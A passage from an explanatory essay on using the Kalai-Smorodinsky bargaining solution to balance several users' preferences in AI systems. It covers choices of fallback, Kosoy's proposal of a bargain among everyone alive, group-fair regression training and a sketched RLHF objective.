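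The remaining axiom, preference for compromise, makes the rule egalitarian. Suppose some people prefer A to C, the rest prefer C to A, and everyone ranks a third option above whichever of the two they like less but not above the one they like more. The group must then rank this compromise at least as high as the worse of A and C. Sprumont points out how poor the compromise may be. For example, a walk round the block that gives each friend 1% of their best case counts as a compromise, and his rule ranks it above both the long hike and the two films. The KS ranking does the same, so anyone who finds this excessive has a reason to doubt both rankings.

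All these rules depend on where the scale starts and ends. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) cites Arrow's 1951 warning that a 0-to-1 scale reacts to options nobody would choose. Suppose the assistant's list also includes a dawn marathon, worth −30 to Ana and 0 to Ben. If Ana's scale starts at her worst available option, plans A, B and C are now worth 1, 0.9 and 0.75 to her. The sums become 1, 1.65 and 1.75, so relative utilitarianism switches from B to C because of a race neither friend would run. The KS solution and Peitler and Schlag's bargaining rule avoid this by starting the scale at the fallback. A bad option can't affect the top of the scale either, because any plan that is better than it for someone and worse for nobody gives Ana at least as much.

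### People who hardly care

The most serious objection to equal relative gains is that they ignore how much each person has at stake. Suppose Ana looks forward to Saturday all week, while Ben would be mildly pleased by a film and mildly bored without one. The KS solution gives each of them 65% of their best case and counts these gains as equal. The result would be the same if Ben cared a hundred times more. This follows from scale invariance, the axiom that keeps arbitrary units from affecting the outcome.

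Pearce's kindergarten example shows how bad this can get. Suppose x and y are the only options and that, without an agreement, every child gets the worse of the two results. The KS solution is then a coin toss, which gives the sick child a 50% chance of dying so that the others can have a 50% chance of a 1,001st toy. Peitler and Schlag's menu-based rule is worse, since it chooses the toys by four to one. Their other rule does better because its scale also covers conceivable options in which one of the healthy children dies, and one more toy is worth almost nothing compared with that.

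A designer can exclude deadly options before bargaining starts, and Sprumont restricts his rule to ethically acceptable options. But most differences in intensity of preference are too ordinary to justify a prohibition, so no sensible list of forbidden outcomes would help Ana when Ben hardly cares about the result.

One argument for rescaling is that numbers meant to measure intensity often measure something else. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or everyone $30. In dollars, the single price benefits adults by $18,750 and costs students $7,500, so it looks better overall. On a 0-to-1 scale, students drop from 0.25 to 0.06 and adults rise only from 0.25 to 0.33, so with equal numbers of students and adults, the separate prices win. Dollars probably exaggerate how much the adults care, because adults tend to have more money. *Justifications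 of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) adds that without rescaling, a person who reports enormous utilities would get everything. These are good reasons to distrust raw numbers, but they don't show that everyone's best case matters equally. *Fair Utilitarianism* remarks that economists have criticised the 0-to-1 scale almost as often as they have used it.

One answer from defenders of bargaining rules is that the objection is based on too small a problem. If Ben cares little about Saturdays, he can let Ana have them in return for something he values more. Suppose the friends also share dinners, and that getting her way is worth 10 to Ana on Saturdays and 1 at dinner, while these values are reversed for Ben. If the assistant settles each question separately by coin toss, each friend can expect 5.5 out of a possible 11. If it settles them together, Ana decides the Saturdays,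 Ben decides the dinners, and each gets 10.

This improvement is a reason for an assistant to bundle decisions where it can. However, bundling only shows how much Ben cares about Saturdays compared with dinners. If he cares very little about either, his 1 and 10 might stand for a tenth of the satisfaction that Ana's numbers do, and the result would be the same. Bundling also requires the same people to share many decisions, which strangers on a forum don't.

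Another answer is that easygoing people often want their friends to be happy, and that Ben's utilities should include this. Suppose half of his utility comes from Ana's relative gain and half from his own. Plan B is then his favourite, A and C each give him 74% as much utility as B, and the KS solution becomes 61% A and 39% B. Ana's relative gain rises from 65% to 84%. Ben's own enjoyment falls from 65% to 29% of what two films would give him, but he accepts the result because he likes to see Ana happy.

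This defence helps only if the person who cares less is also the kinder one. If Ben is both lukewarm and selfish, he still gets his full share. Including Ben's concern for Ana also counts her enjoyment twice, once for her and once through him, so if two people care equally about Saturdays, the considerate one gets less of what they enjoy. An assistant could ask its users to leave their concern for each other out of their answers, but then this defence would no longer work.

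The boldest answer is to stop claiming that bargaining solutions are fair. A perfectly selfish person bargains just as hard whether their preferences are strong or weak, so intensity doesn't affect what they will accept. On this view, bargaining solutions are for parties who might otherwise fight, such as two alien species dividing resources, and what matters is what each side could get without an agreement.

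That may be right about aliens, but it removes the main reason to use the rule for friends who share an assistant. They aren't threatening each other, and they want a mediator who takes account of what matters to them. Even if hard bargaining were the standard, the KS solution wouldn't be the obvious choice, since patient negotiators who take turns making offers end up at the Nash solution.

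## Choosing the fallback and each user's best case

The KS solution lies on the line from the fallback to the ideal point, so moving either point usually moves the solution. In the Saturday example, Ana and Ben could choose a long hike (A), a walk and a film (B), or two films (C). With both fallbacks at 0, the KS solution was 6.52 for Ana and 2.61 for Ben. If a neighbour offers to keep Ben company whenever the friends can't agree, and this raises his fallback from 0 to 1, the solution moves to 5.85 for Ana and 3.03 for Ben.

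The offer helps Ben in two ways. He starts from 1 instead of 0, and Ana's best case falls from 10 to 8.67 because her best case can no longer leave him with less than 1. Giving both the same relative gain, now 67.5%, requires a mix of 97.5% B and 2.5% C. Compared with the outcome without the offer, Ben gets 0.42 more and Ana gets 0.67 less, even though Ben never spends a Saturday with the neighbour.

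The Nash solution is plan B with or without the offer. It would give Ben more than 3 only if his fallback rose above 2.

### How much each rule rewards a better fallback

If a better fallback brings a better deal, people have a reason to invest money and effort in improving theirs. *Pre-bargaining Investment Implies a Pareto Ranking of Bargaining Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2022) models this kind of investment, such as countries arming or litigants hiring lawyers before they negotiate. In the model, each person's fallback depends on how much they invest compared with the average, and every investment shrinks what the group can share. In equilibrium everyone invests the same amount, so nobody's fallback improves and there is less to divide. People waste more under bargaining rules that respond more strongly to the fallback.

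Rachmilevitch shows that, for two people in symmetric positions, the Nash solution responds more strongly than the KS solution to a change in one person's fallback if the edge of the feasible set is a smooth curve. Suppose the feasible set is a quarter circle of radius 1. Both rules give each person 0.707 when the fallbacks are 0. If Ana's fallback rises to 0.2, she gets 0.759 under the Nash solution and 0.745 under the KS solution. The KS solution causes less waste on problems of this kind, and Rachmilevitch concludes that it is the better rule.

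He also points out that the order reverses if the efficient edge is two straight lines that meet at a compromise. This exception matters a lot for an AI system because an assistant that mixes plans from a finite list always has a feasible set with corners. Those corners are why the neighbour's offer moved the KS solution but not the Nash solution. So the argument from waste favours KS for some divisions of a budget, but not in general for choices among a few plans.

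The paper also makes the stronger claim that, on problems like the quarter circle, a very small rise in one person's fallback doesn't move the KS solution at all. This looks like a mistake, because the derivation draws the line to the ideal point from the old fallback instead of the new one. When the line starts from the new fallback, Ana gains about 0.15 for each unit of a small rise under KS, compared with 0.25 under Nash, so KS is still the less sensitive of the two rules.

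### What "no agreement" means for an AI system

The designer of a shared assistant has to decide what happens when its users fail to agree, whereas two countries in that position already know roughly what happens next. The table gives five possible fallbacks for the Saturday plans, with invented but plausible numbers.

| If the friends don't agree | Fallback (Ana, Ben) | KS solution | Nash solution |
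|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives no answer | 0, 0 | 6.52, 2.61 | 6.00, 3.00 |
| The reference model decides | 5, 0 | 7.71, 1.72 | 7.50, 1.88 |
| They carry on as before, with two films | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Each uses a separate assistant | 6, 1 | 7.33, 2.00 | 7.33, 2.00 |
| One friend, drawn at random, decides | 5, 2 | 6.40, 2.70 | 6.17, 2.88 |

Giving no answer favours whoever can most easily do without one, even though it looks neutral. If a Saturday at home were miserable for Ana, say −10 instead of 0, the KS solution would give her 5.45 instead of 6.52, just as being desperate for a deal would weaken her position in a real negotiation.

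The fallback can be the reference model, which is the version of the system from before preference training. Developers can run it and measure what each user gets. (In other kinds of machine learning, a simple baseline predictor can serve as the fallback.) Using the reference model favours the people it already served well. In the table, it suggests the long hike to the friends every other week and nothing in the other weeks. Ben then ends up with 1.72, because the bargain starts from a model that did not account for him.

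Using the status quo as the fallback favours people who already do well under it. If the friends have watched two films every Saturday so far, Ben already has his best case. Any change would make him worse off, so bargaining can't improve things for Ana, who keeps getting nothing. This makes it a poor fallback when the complaint is about the status quo.

A separate assistant for each user is probably the most realistic fallback for people who can leave. It favours people who are happy on their own, like Ana with her solitary hikes, and people who can pay for a better model. Rachmilevitch's worry about waste applies here too, because a user might keep an expensive subscription just to strengthen their claim on the shared system.

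Sometimes the parties would fight if they failed to agree. Esteban's *A Theory of Agreements in the Shadow of Conflict* builds a bargaining solution on this idea. A "disagreement function" gives the outcome of a conflict over any given set of options, and the parties reach their agreement through a sequence of partial agreements that reflect their relative power. This is reasonable as a prediction, but it gives stronger parties a larger share.

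Threats make the problem worse. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses a solution in which each player names a strategy to follow if talks fail, and the two strategies determine the fallback. A player can then gain by naming a strategy that hurts the other player more than it hurts them. The post's aim is to find "kinder fallback points" instead. This seems clearly right for friends who share an assistant, since there is no reason to let Ana improve her Saturdays by threatening to ruin Ben's.

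A designer can also choose the default for its effects on the negotiation. Anbarci and Celik (2025), in *Ideal Default for Resolving Disputes Efficiently*, study arbitration between two parties when each knows only its own favourite outcome and the designer must set the default without knowing either. They look for the best default, with attention to the parties who are hardest to satisfy.

### Which best case counts

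The best-case point, at the other end of the line, needs as much care as the fallback. Suppose a mountain race replaces the long hike. The race is worth 14 to Ana and −2 to Ben, who has to carry the bags. If both fallbacks are 0, what is Ana's best case?

If Ana's best case must leave Ben at or above his fallback, it is a mixture of the race and plan B, worth 10.8 to her. The KS solution then gives Ana 6.78 and Ben 2.51. If her best case may ignore Ben's fallback, it is the race, worth 14 to her, and the solution gives Ana 7.41 and Ben 2.12. Ben gets 0.39 less in the second case because Ana's best case is a day he would never accept.

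The 1975 rule uses the limited version, according to Rachmilevitch. The lecture notes *Barganing solutions* (2026) reach the same result by removing every outcome below somebody's fallback before bargaining starts, on the grounds that people would reject it. Once those outcomes are gone, the two definitions agree. They differ only when someone computes the best cases from the full list of plans, as in Raiffa's closely related rule.

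The limited definition is much safer when users may wish each other harm. Suppose Ana thinks of a harsher plan worth 38 to her and −17 to Ben. With these numbers, the plan adds nothing that both could accept, because every acceptable mixture of it with the old plans was already available. The solution stays at 6.78 for Ana and 2.51 for Ben under the limited definition, but moves to 9.24 and 0.97 under the other. With that other definition, a user could gain just by liking a harmful plan strongly enough.

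This protection depends on estimating the fallback accurately. If the assistant underestimates what Ben would have without an agreement, Ana's best case can include outcomes that leave him worse off than he would be without one.

Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, observes that Nash's axioms give different results depending on whether people measure gains from no agreement or sacrifices from an ideal. The KS solution gives the same result either way, because equal relative gains are also equal relative concessions. But it depends on both the fallback and the ideal point, so an error in either distorts the result.

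### A bargain among everyone alive

The most ambitious use of these ideas in alignment is in Vanessa Kosoy's comments on Wei Dai's 2021 post "Morality is Scary". Dai's post argues that most people pick up their moral beliefs by competing for status within their group rather than by careful reflection, and that those beliefs have often been appalling. Dai therefore fears many futures in which AI systems do what people want.

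Kosoy replied that a reasonable way of combining people's values should guarantee at least a private utopia for each person, as isolated from the others as that person likes. Groups who want to live together could share one. She offered this as a lower bound that is easy to imagine.

To achieve this, she proposed a bargain in which every living person is a user of the AI system and the fallback is that everyone dies. She considers that fallback natural if the alternative to building an aligned system is an unaligned one that kills everybody. Each person would then get an outcome they consider at least as good as death.

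One advantage of using extinction as the fallback is that, unlike the status quo, it gives rich people and powerful states no head start. But it is a poor prediction of what would happen without an agreement. A small group in control of such a system could do far better for itself than die, and Kosoy acknowledges that the group might impose its own preferences. Extinction also gives people very little protection as a fallback. The 1975 definition excludes outcomes that leave anyone worse off than the fallback when it sets each person's best case. If the fallback is extinction, this excludes only outcomes that a victim would consider worse than death.

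Kosoy prefers the KS solution to the Nash solution because of how the Nash solution might treat famous or infamous people to whom millions would like to do unpleasant things. She expects it to leave them better off than dead but possibly worse off than in a private utopia.

Suppose a kind plan gives everybody a private utopia, while a cruel plan leaves one notorious man no better off than dead and gives a million other people an extra 0.001% each from seeing it. The Nash solution multiplies those million gains together, so it selects the cruel plan 90% of the time and the man gets a tenth of his best case. The KS solution selects the cruel plan about once in 100,000 draws, because it gives the man's relative gain as much weight as any other person's, however many people benefit from the cruel plan.

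According to Kosoy, the KS solution should deliver the private utopias unless enormous differences between users' best cases prevent this. The rule ignores units, so the differences that matter are in how far a private utopia takes each user towards their best case.

Suppose ten people divide all the available resources. Nine of them want as much as they can get and value every unit equally. The tenth, Cleo, wants only a house and a garden, which would take 1% of the total. She values every unit equally up to that point and has no use for more. An equal division would give her ten times what she needs. The KS solution gives everyone 11.1% of their best case, so Cleo gets about a ninth of what she wants.

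| Rule | Cleo's relative gain | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| KS | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Nash | 100% | 11.0% |

The KS solution and leximin both leave most of Cleo's modest wishes unmet to improve the others' results by a tenth of a percentage point. If a thousand people each wanted the whole universe, everybody's relative gain would be at most about 0.1%, even for the billions who would have been content with very little. This seems a more serious problem for the proposal than Kosoy's brief caveat suggests. She thinks most people care little about what happens far away from them, which may well be true, but a thousand exceptions among eight billion people would be enough to cause the problem.

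### Bargaining twice

Dai asked why the bargain wouldn't protect everyone except some person X if a large block of people wanted to simulate X in order to punish X, and only X and a few others objected. Kosoy answered with a two-stage procedure meant to weaken "nosy" preferences, which are preferences about how other people live.

She divides everything a user might care about into three parts: the user's own experiences xᵢ, the other users' experiences x₋ᵢ, and everything that no user can observe directly, y.

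1. Replace each user's utility function uᵢ with a version that assumes the other users' experiences are whatever user i would like best: Dᵢuᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the maximum over x′ of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y). Kosoy calls Dᵢ a "denosing" operator.
2. Bargain over these altered utilities, with everyone's death as the fallback. The result is a policy or a lottery over policies.
3. Work out what that result is worth to each user under their true utilities.
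4. Bargain again over the true utilities, with the values from step 3 as the new fallback.

Suppose Ben disapproves of the way Ana lives. If she lives as she likes, the outcome is worth 10 to her and 7 to him. If she conforms, it is worth 2 to her and 10 to him. Death is worth 0 to both. Under a single KS bargain, Ana conforms 27% of the time, and each of them gets 7.82.

In Kosoy's procedure, the altered version of Ben's utility is 10 whether or not Ana conforms, because it assumes that her experiences are as he would wish. Making her conform would not raise it, so the first bargain lets her live as she likes. Ana's true utility is then 10 and Ben's is 7, and these become the fallback. Ana already has her best case, so the second bargain changes nothing. Ben could still get her to conform by offering her something she values more than living as she does now.

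The second bargain also allows exchanges. In Kosoy's example, two people's private utopias each contain something that revolts the other person but isn't very important to its owner. Suppose each item raises its owner's utility by 1 and lowers the other person's by 4, and each person would have a utility of 9 without the items. The first bargain lets both keep their items, which gives each a true utility of 6. In the second, both give up their items and get 9.

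Under the KS rule, replacing the fallback with an interim agreement generally changes the final result. For example, the random draw in the earlier table moved the outcome from (6.52, 2.61) to (6.40, 2.70). Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, considers people who want an interim deal while they wait to learn whether more options will appear. He shows that requiring some such deal to leave the final outcome unchanged, together with other axioms, singles out the proportional solutions, a family that includes the egalitarian one. The first bargain in Kosoy's procedure, by contrast, is meant to change the result by taking away the power people get from minding each other's business.

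The first bargain ignores how Ben feels about Ana's life, so once those feelings are counted, he could find its outcome worse than death. The second bargain would then start from that outcome, and the original guarantee that everybody gets something at least as good as death would no longer hold for him. People who accept this are in effect saying that some objections to other people's lives deserve no veto.

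### Copies, extremists and people not yet born

Commenters on Dai's post found several gaps in the procedure. One imagined a user who wants an experience that contains a detailed simulation of another user suffering. Such an experience doesn't fit the division into "my experiences" and "your experiences". If the first user may choose freely, the suffering is already part of the new fallback, and the victim can't bargain it away. If the simulated person counts as a user, the first user may get the reverse of what they wanted. In the commenter's example, someone who wants to experience Hitler's suffering instead experiences Hitler's fantasies coming true.

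A ban on such simulations would be hard to define. The same commenter suggested that a person's mind may already be a collection of smaller minds, and that separate people might later merge. Someone might also want to become a suffering copy of another person, or to make ten billion copies of themselves and convert them all.

Kosoy's answer is still a research direction. It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, her mathematical framework for agents that are part of the physical world. She hopes for an operator that alters a user's utility function so that running or evaluating another user's "source code" falls outside the user's concern. Almost anything would then satisfy a wish to watch that person suffer, because almost anything could count as the simulation under the altered function. She was cautiously optimistic, but admitted that the framework has an unsolved problem worse than the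 ones under discussion. The commenter replied that a user might get round the operator by describing the victim indirectly, for instance by asking for strong evidence that the sufferer is the real person.

People with extreme moral views are a problem even without simulations. Suppose one person in the single bargain with death as the fallback believes that any future with people in it is worse than extinction. Every outcome with survivors is then worse for this person than the fallback, so the only permissible agreement is that everybody dies. Kosoy saw the problem and suggested filtering out extreme users if necessary.

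Another participant thought that among eight billion people such views were almost certain to exist, and could see no principled way to choose whom to remove. Suppose one person accepts only a world without religion and another accepts only a world where everyone is religious. Removing either one makes an agreement possible, but the bargaining rule doesn't determine which one to remove. The participant also saw no use in assuming that extreme views come from poor reasoning, because they expected unusual moral positions to be more common among intelligent and creative people, who can think their way to conclusions that others would never reach.

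The two-stage procedure reduces the need for a filter, since it ignores objections to other users' experiences in the first bargain. But it doesn't cover objections to things that no user observes, such as the suffering of beings created later. For extreme users, Kosoy suggested a stronger operator that also assumes everything unobservable is as they would wish. The procedure can't apply this operator to everyone, because then nobody's preferences would determine what happens unobserved. Somebody therefore has to choose whose preferences to alter, which is milder than choosing whom to filter but no more principled. A rule aimed at people who are too willing to accept extinction might catch altruists who worry about extreme suffering in the future. Kosoy was content to apply the operator to people who would really choose extinction to prevent suffering, and doubted that there were many.

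Kosoy wouldn't count future people as users, because the AI system can reliably identify only people who exist when it starts and only their consent is needed to launch it. If existing people want future generations to do well, their utilities already include this.

The commenter who raised the problem of copies wasn't sure that was enough. Suppose 90% of people want newcomers to join later rounds of bargaining as equals, and 10% refuse to give up any influence. If the process repeats, those who never share power might end up with nearly all of it. Kosoy replied that the bargain happens only once, so the 10% would keep roughly their 10%, which she considered acceptable in exchange for their support. The commenter later withdrew most of the objection, reasoning that the first bargain ought to produce any better arrangement that existed.

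But her figure of 10% doesn't follow from the KS rule. Whether to admit newcomers is a shared decision, and on shared decisions the KS solution ignores how many people hold the same view. If the two camps disagreed only about this and were otherwise alike, 10% of humanity would have as much influence as the other 90%. The rule would protect a small group that wants to keep its power, just as it protects one hated man from a million enemies. She said elsewhere in the discussion that the bargaining system gives large groups an advantage over small ones, which is true of the Nash solution, and of KS when people divide resources.

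Dai's own objection was that a utilitarian who cares about the total happiness in the universe might find a few billion private utopias almost as disappointing as extinction, because so much more would have been possible. Kosoy answered that hardly anyone is a utilitarian of this kind, and that she wanted an outcome most people could accept without fighting over the AI system. If most people turned out to be such utilitarians, the bargain would reflect that.

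Dai, who isn't a committed utilitarian either, doesn't yet know which values are right and wants the future to leave room to find out. A bargain over today's utilities would leave that room only if the people involved want to keep reflecting, and "Morality is Scary" doubts that they do. Kosoy thinks this problem arises even when aligning an AI system with one person, and would solve it for that case first. The proposal also assumes that the system can read everyone's true utilities, although users would have reasons to misstate them. Kosoy's partial remedy is to give each user an "AI lawyer".

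## Using equal relative gains as a training objective

Kosoy's proposal needs an AI system that can read the preferences of everyone alive. The KS rule also has a much more modest use in machine learning, where one model often serves some groups of people better than others. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, the statisticians Jiwoo Han, Moulinath Banerjee and Yuekai Sun treat the groups as parties to a bargain and train the model to give them equal relative gains.

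Their models predict outcomes such as a worker's income. A group's risk R is the model's average error on members of that group, so a lower risk is better. The bargaining problem then has the following parts.

- The parties are the groups, and each group's utility is its risk with a minus sign.
- The feasible set contains every combination of risks that some model of the chosen type can achieve.
- The fallback is the risk under a baseline predictor f₀, such as one that predicts the average income for everybody.
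- A group's best case is its risk under f*, the model that suits this group best.

For a model f and a group g, the relative gain is

ρ_g(f) = (R_g(f₀) − R_g(f)) / (R_g(f₀) − R_g(f*_g))

A ρ of 0 means the model is no better for the group than the baseline, and a ρ of 1 means it is as good as a model built for that group alone. Training maximizes the smallest ρ across groups.

The main example uses the 2018 American Community Survey to predict incomes in North Dakota from workers' ages. If white and non-white workers each had their own model, knowing a worker's age would reduce the error about ten times as much for non-white workers. A single model has to use the same relationship between age and income for both groups.

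A common method called minimax regret minimises the largest gap between any group's risk and that group's own optimum. In North Dakota it gives white workers a relative gain of −74% and non-white workers 82%. If the largest possible gain were 10 units for white workers and 100 for non-white workers, the two groups would end up 17.4 and 18 units short of their optimums. White workers' shortfall would exceed the 10 units they could have gained, so their predictions would be worse than if the model had ignored age. Maximising the smallest relative gain gives both groups 57%.

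This is clearly better for white workers, but it's less clear that it's fairer overall. In the same units, white workers gain about 13 and non-white workers lose 25. Both groups' errors are in predicted log income, so they share a natural scale, which the KS rule discards. Whether that is appropriate depends on what the predictions are for. If a lender uses them, an error of a given size probably does about as much damage to a person in either group.

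### How other fairness methods fit in

Han and colleagues show that several existing methods for protecting the worst-served group are bargaining solutions under the same translation.

| Method | What it does | Bargaining solution | Affected by a change in one group's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin relative improvement | Maximises the smallest relative gain | KS | No |
| Maximin explained variance | Maximises the smallest absolute gain over the baseline | Egalitarian | Yes |
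| Minimax regret | Minimises the largest shortfall from a group's own optimum | Equal loss | Yes |
| Group DRO | Minimises the largest group risk | Rawlsian | Yes |
| Product of gains | Maximises the product of gains over the baseline | Nash | No |

(DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation. The Rawlsian solution maximises the smallest utility without reference to any fallback.)

Their rule guarantees that no group ends up below the baseline, provided that the baseline predictor is one of the available models. That predictor gives every group a relative gain of 0, so the largest achievable minimum is at least 0. Minimax regret has no such guarantee, as the North Dakota example shows. Maximin explained variance does, by the same argument, so protection from harm isn't a reason to prefer the KS solution to the egalitarian one. A better reason is that equalizing absolute gains goes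 wrong in the opposite direction from minimax regret. In North Dakota, it would use nearly all the information that age carries about white workers' incomes and serve non-white workers poorly.

The paper also overstates what individual monotonicity implies when it concludes that a richer class of models benefits every group. The axiom applies only if the other groups' best cases stay the same, and a richer class will usually improve those too.

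Han and colleagues also depart slightly from the 1975 rule by defining a group's best case as its own optimum, even if the model that achieves it leaves another group below the baseline. In North Dakota, for example, white workers are already below the baseline when non-white workers get 82%. Under the original definition, the best case for non-white workers would be the most they could get with white workers at the baseline. The two reported outcomes imply that this is between 68% and 82% of their own optimum. The rule would then give white workers somewhat more than 57%, and non-white workers somewhat less.

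### When one model is as good as a lottery

No single plan equalised Ana and Ben's relative gains, so their assistant needed a lottery. A bank would not want to draw lots over which model to apply to a customer, and Han and colleagues prove that for some types of model it doesn't need to.

Their main condition is that the error is a continuous, convex function of the model's parameters, so averaging the parameters of two models never gives a higher error than the average of their errors. The parameters must also come from a closed, bounded and convex set, and each group's average error, called its risk, must be finite. A lottery between two models gives each group the average of the two risks, and the model with averaged parameters gives each group that risk or a lower one. So even if the set of achievable risks is not convex, its efficient edge is the same as if lotteries were available,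 which is all that Kalai and Smorodinsky's theorem needs.

If the error is strictly convex, only one model maximises the smallest relative gain. This model is also the leximin solution, so even with three or more groups, no group can gain more without another losing. Equal relative gains lacked this property when all three friends stayed at home. Linear regression and logistic regression meet the basic conditions, and so do kernel methods, which fit smooth curves of limited complexity. Neural networks generally don't, because averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one.

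In practice, developers estimate risks from a sample. The paper proves that, with high probability, the smallest relative gain of the fitted model falls short of the best achievable value by at most

(C / Δ) × (the largest error in the estimated group risks)

where C is a constant and Δ is the smallest amount by which any group could improve on the baseline. Under standard conditions, the error in a group's estimated risk shrinks with the square root of the number of people sampled from that group. Halving it therefore takes four times as much data. Han and colleagues point out that minimax regret has the same rate. But dividing by potential gains has a cost, because a group with little to gain makes Δ small. If Δ is ten times smaller, the same precision takes a hundred times as much data.

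### How uneven real groups are

North Dakota could be an exception, so Han and colleagues checked how often groups differ in how much they stand to gain. For each of the 50 US states, they grouped full-time workers by sex or by race and predicted their log incomes from age, education, marital status, or whether the worker was the head of the household, using one of these at a time. For each of the 400 resulting combinations, they fitted linear models with 10,001 different weightings of the two groups to trace the whole efficient edge, then found the point that each fairness method would choose.

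The ratio of the two groups' potential gains ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. It was between 0.8 and 1.25 in only 27% of the combinations, and in 26% one group could gain more than twice as much as the other. The differences were larger between racial groups than between men and women. When the model used head-of-household status, the racial groups' potential gains differed by more than a factor of two in 86% of states. When it used education to predict men's and women's incomes, their potential gains differed by that much in 4% of states.

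The paper looks at six combinations in detail. In Hawaii, age is about 3.5 times as useful for predicting white workers' incomes as for predicting non-white workers', and minimax regret gives white workers 78% of their potential gain and non-white workers 24%. In North Dakota, education is three times as useful for predicting women's incomes as men's, and minimax regret gives women 58% of their potential gain and men −28%. Three others come from California and Hawaii and have ratios of about two. In all six, minimax regret favours the group with more to gain in absolute terms, while the KS rule gives both groups the same relative gain.

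The second result was certain in advance because the rule is meant to give two groups equal relative gains. The informative finding is how common large differences are. Some of them arise because the model uses only one fact about each worker. With all four facts in the model, the ratios move towards 1 in California (1.22 by sex and 1.14 by race) but remain at 1.71 by race in Hawaii and 0.32 by race in North Dakota.

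For models too complicated for this exhaustive search, Han and colleagues first train the model to minimize average error, then adjust the groups' weights step by step so that the group with the lowest relative gain counts for more. They report that the results matched the exact solutions in every combination they considered. The same kind of update would work for a language model.

### A derivation for language models

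No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on several users' rewards using the KS solution. Cai and colleagues' list of representative welfare-based methods for conflicting preferences includes a version of Nash bargaining and several group-robust methods, but not KS. The closest method is probably MaxMin-RLHF, from Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), which maximises the smallest expected reward instead of the smallest relative gain.

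Somebody may have used an equivalent objective under another name. *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019), which applies the rule to engineering problems with many competing goals, notes that a method Wierzbicki published in 1980 is close to the rule. That method compares options with a reference point and maximises the smallest score, but its description doesn't mention bargaining.

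In theory, the objective is fairly easy to adapt to a language model. The method below is derived from the standard training set-up and has not been tested.

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and let π_ref be the reference model. User i has a reward model with scores r_i(x, y), and J_i(π) is the average score of the model's responses over all prompts. The divergence D(π) measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own responses, and it is 0 only if the two models behave identically. The training problem is to maximise t subject to two conditions:

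(J_i(π) − d_i) / (a_i − d_i) ≥ t for every user i

D(π) ≤ κ

The natural fallback d_i is the reference model's average score. The best case a_i is the highest J_i a model can reach within the same limit κ without putting any other user below their own fallback.

The achievable combinations of average rewards form a convex set. Given any two models within the divergence limit, a weighted coin toss for each prompt can decide which one answers. This lottery fits how language models work, since they already choose their responses at random. Each user's average reward is then the weighted average of the rewards under the two models. The combined system also stays within the limit, because the divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the two divergences. The bargaining problem is therefore well defined without any condition on the model's parameters.

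Two of the earlier guarantees follow. The reference model is always allowed because its divergence is 0, so nobody's average reward has to fall below the fallback. A random draw among the n users' best-case models is also within the limit, so everyone can still get at least 1/n of their best case.

Scale invariance also suits reward models. Comparisons between responses reveal only differences in score, so adding 5 to all of a user's scores for a prompt doesn't change the reward model's predictions. The spread of a user's scores is also an unreliable measure of how much they care, because a user who answers comparisons erratically gets scores that lie closer together.

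Relative gains are unaffected by this spread only if the limit applies to the divergence itself. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) trains language models on several rewards through a kind of negotiation. It uses a common alternative to such a limit, which is to subtract the same divergence penalty from each reward. If a developer computed relative gains from those penalised rewards, multiplying one user's scores by ten would make the penalty matter less for that user and change the result.

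The choice of fallback is harder to defend. Han and colleagues advise against using a fallback that is already a compromise between the groups, because a group that is happy with it has no reason to bargain, and the possible gains no longer measure what the model could do for each group. They allow an existing model as the fallback if it can clearly be interpreted as the status quo. A reference model meets that condition, but developers usually train it on data from many people, so it is also the kind of compromise Han and colleagues warn against.

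### The solution is a tilted reference model

The smallest relative gain is hard to optimise directly, because the user who has it can change during training. A standard trick is to rewrite it as the minimum of a weighted average. If g_i is user i's relative gain, and the weights w_i are at least 0 and add up to 1, then the smallest gain equals the lowest possible value of Σ w_ig_i, which is reached by putting all the weight on the worst-off user. Training then becomes a two-player game in which one player chooses the model to maximise this average and the other chooses the weights to minimise it.

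The set of achievable rewards is convex, so by the minimax theorem it makes no difference which side moves first. Therefore, for some set of weights, the KS solution is among the models with the highest weighted average.

For any given weights, the best model within a binding limit on divergence has a known form:

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp[(1/β) × Σ w_ir_i(x, y)/(a_i − d_i)] / Z(x)

This is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards responses that score well on the weighted sum. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. β is the weight on the divergence penalty, which is high if the limit is tight and low if it is loose. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the result, so the gain in weighted score from such a move must equal β times the resulting increase in divergence. That increase depends on the logarithm of π/π_ref, so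 solving for π gives an exponential.

The developer can find the weights by playing the opponent's side of the contest. After each round of training, the developer measures each user's relative gain g_i, multiplies that user's weight w_i by exp(−ηg_i), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This always raises the weight of the user with the lowest relative gain.

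The Saturday plans show how this works, with staying at home as the fallback and no limit on divergence at first. The long hike (A) gives Ana a relative gain of 1 and Ben 0, the walk and film (B) gives them 0.60 and 0.75, and the two films (C) give them 0 and 1. With equal weights, B scores 0.675 and A and C each score 0.5, so training settles on B. Ana has the lower relative gain under B, so her weight rises. When the weights reach 0.652 for Ana and 0.348 for Ben, A and B tie at 0.652. If Ana's weight rises any further, A wins, Ben's relative gain falls to 0, and his weight jumps back up.

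These are the weights of 3 and 4 from the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem, converted to relative gains. As before, a fixed weighted sum can't single out the KS lottery of 87% B and 13% A because of the tie. With slightly different weights, the best choice is either to always pick A or to always pick B.

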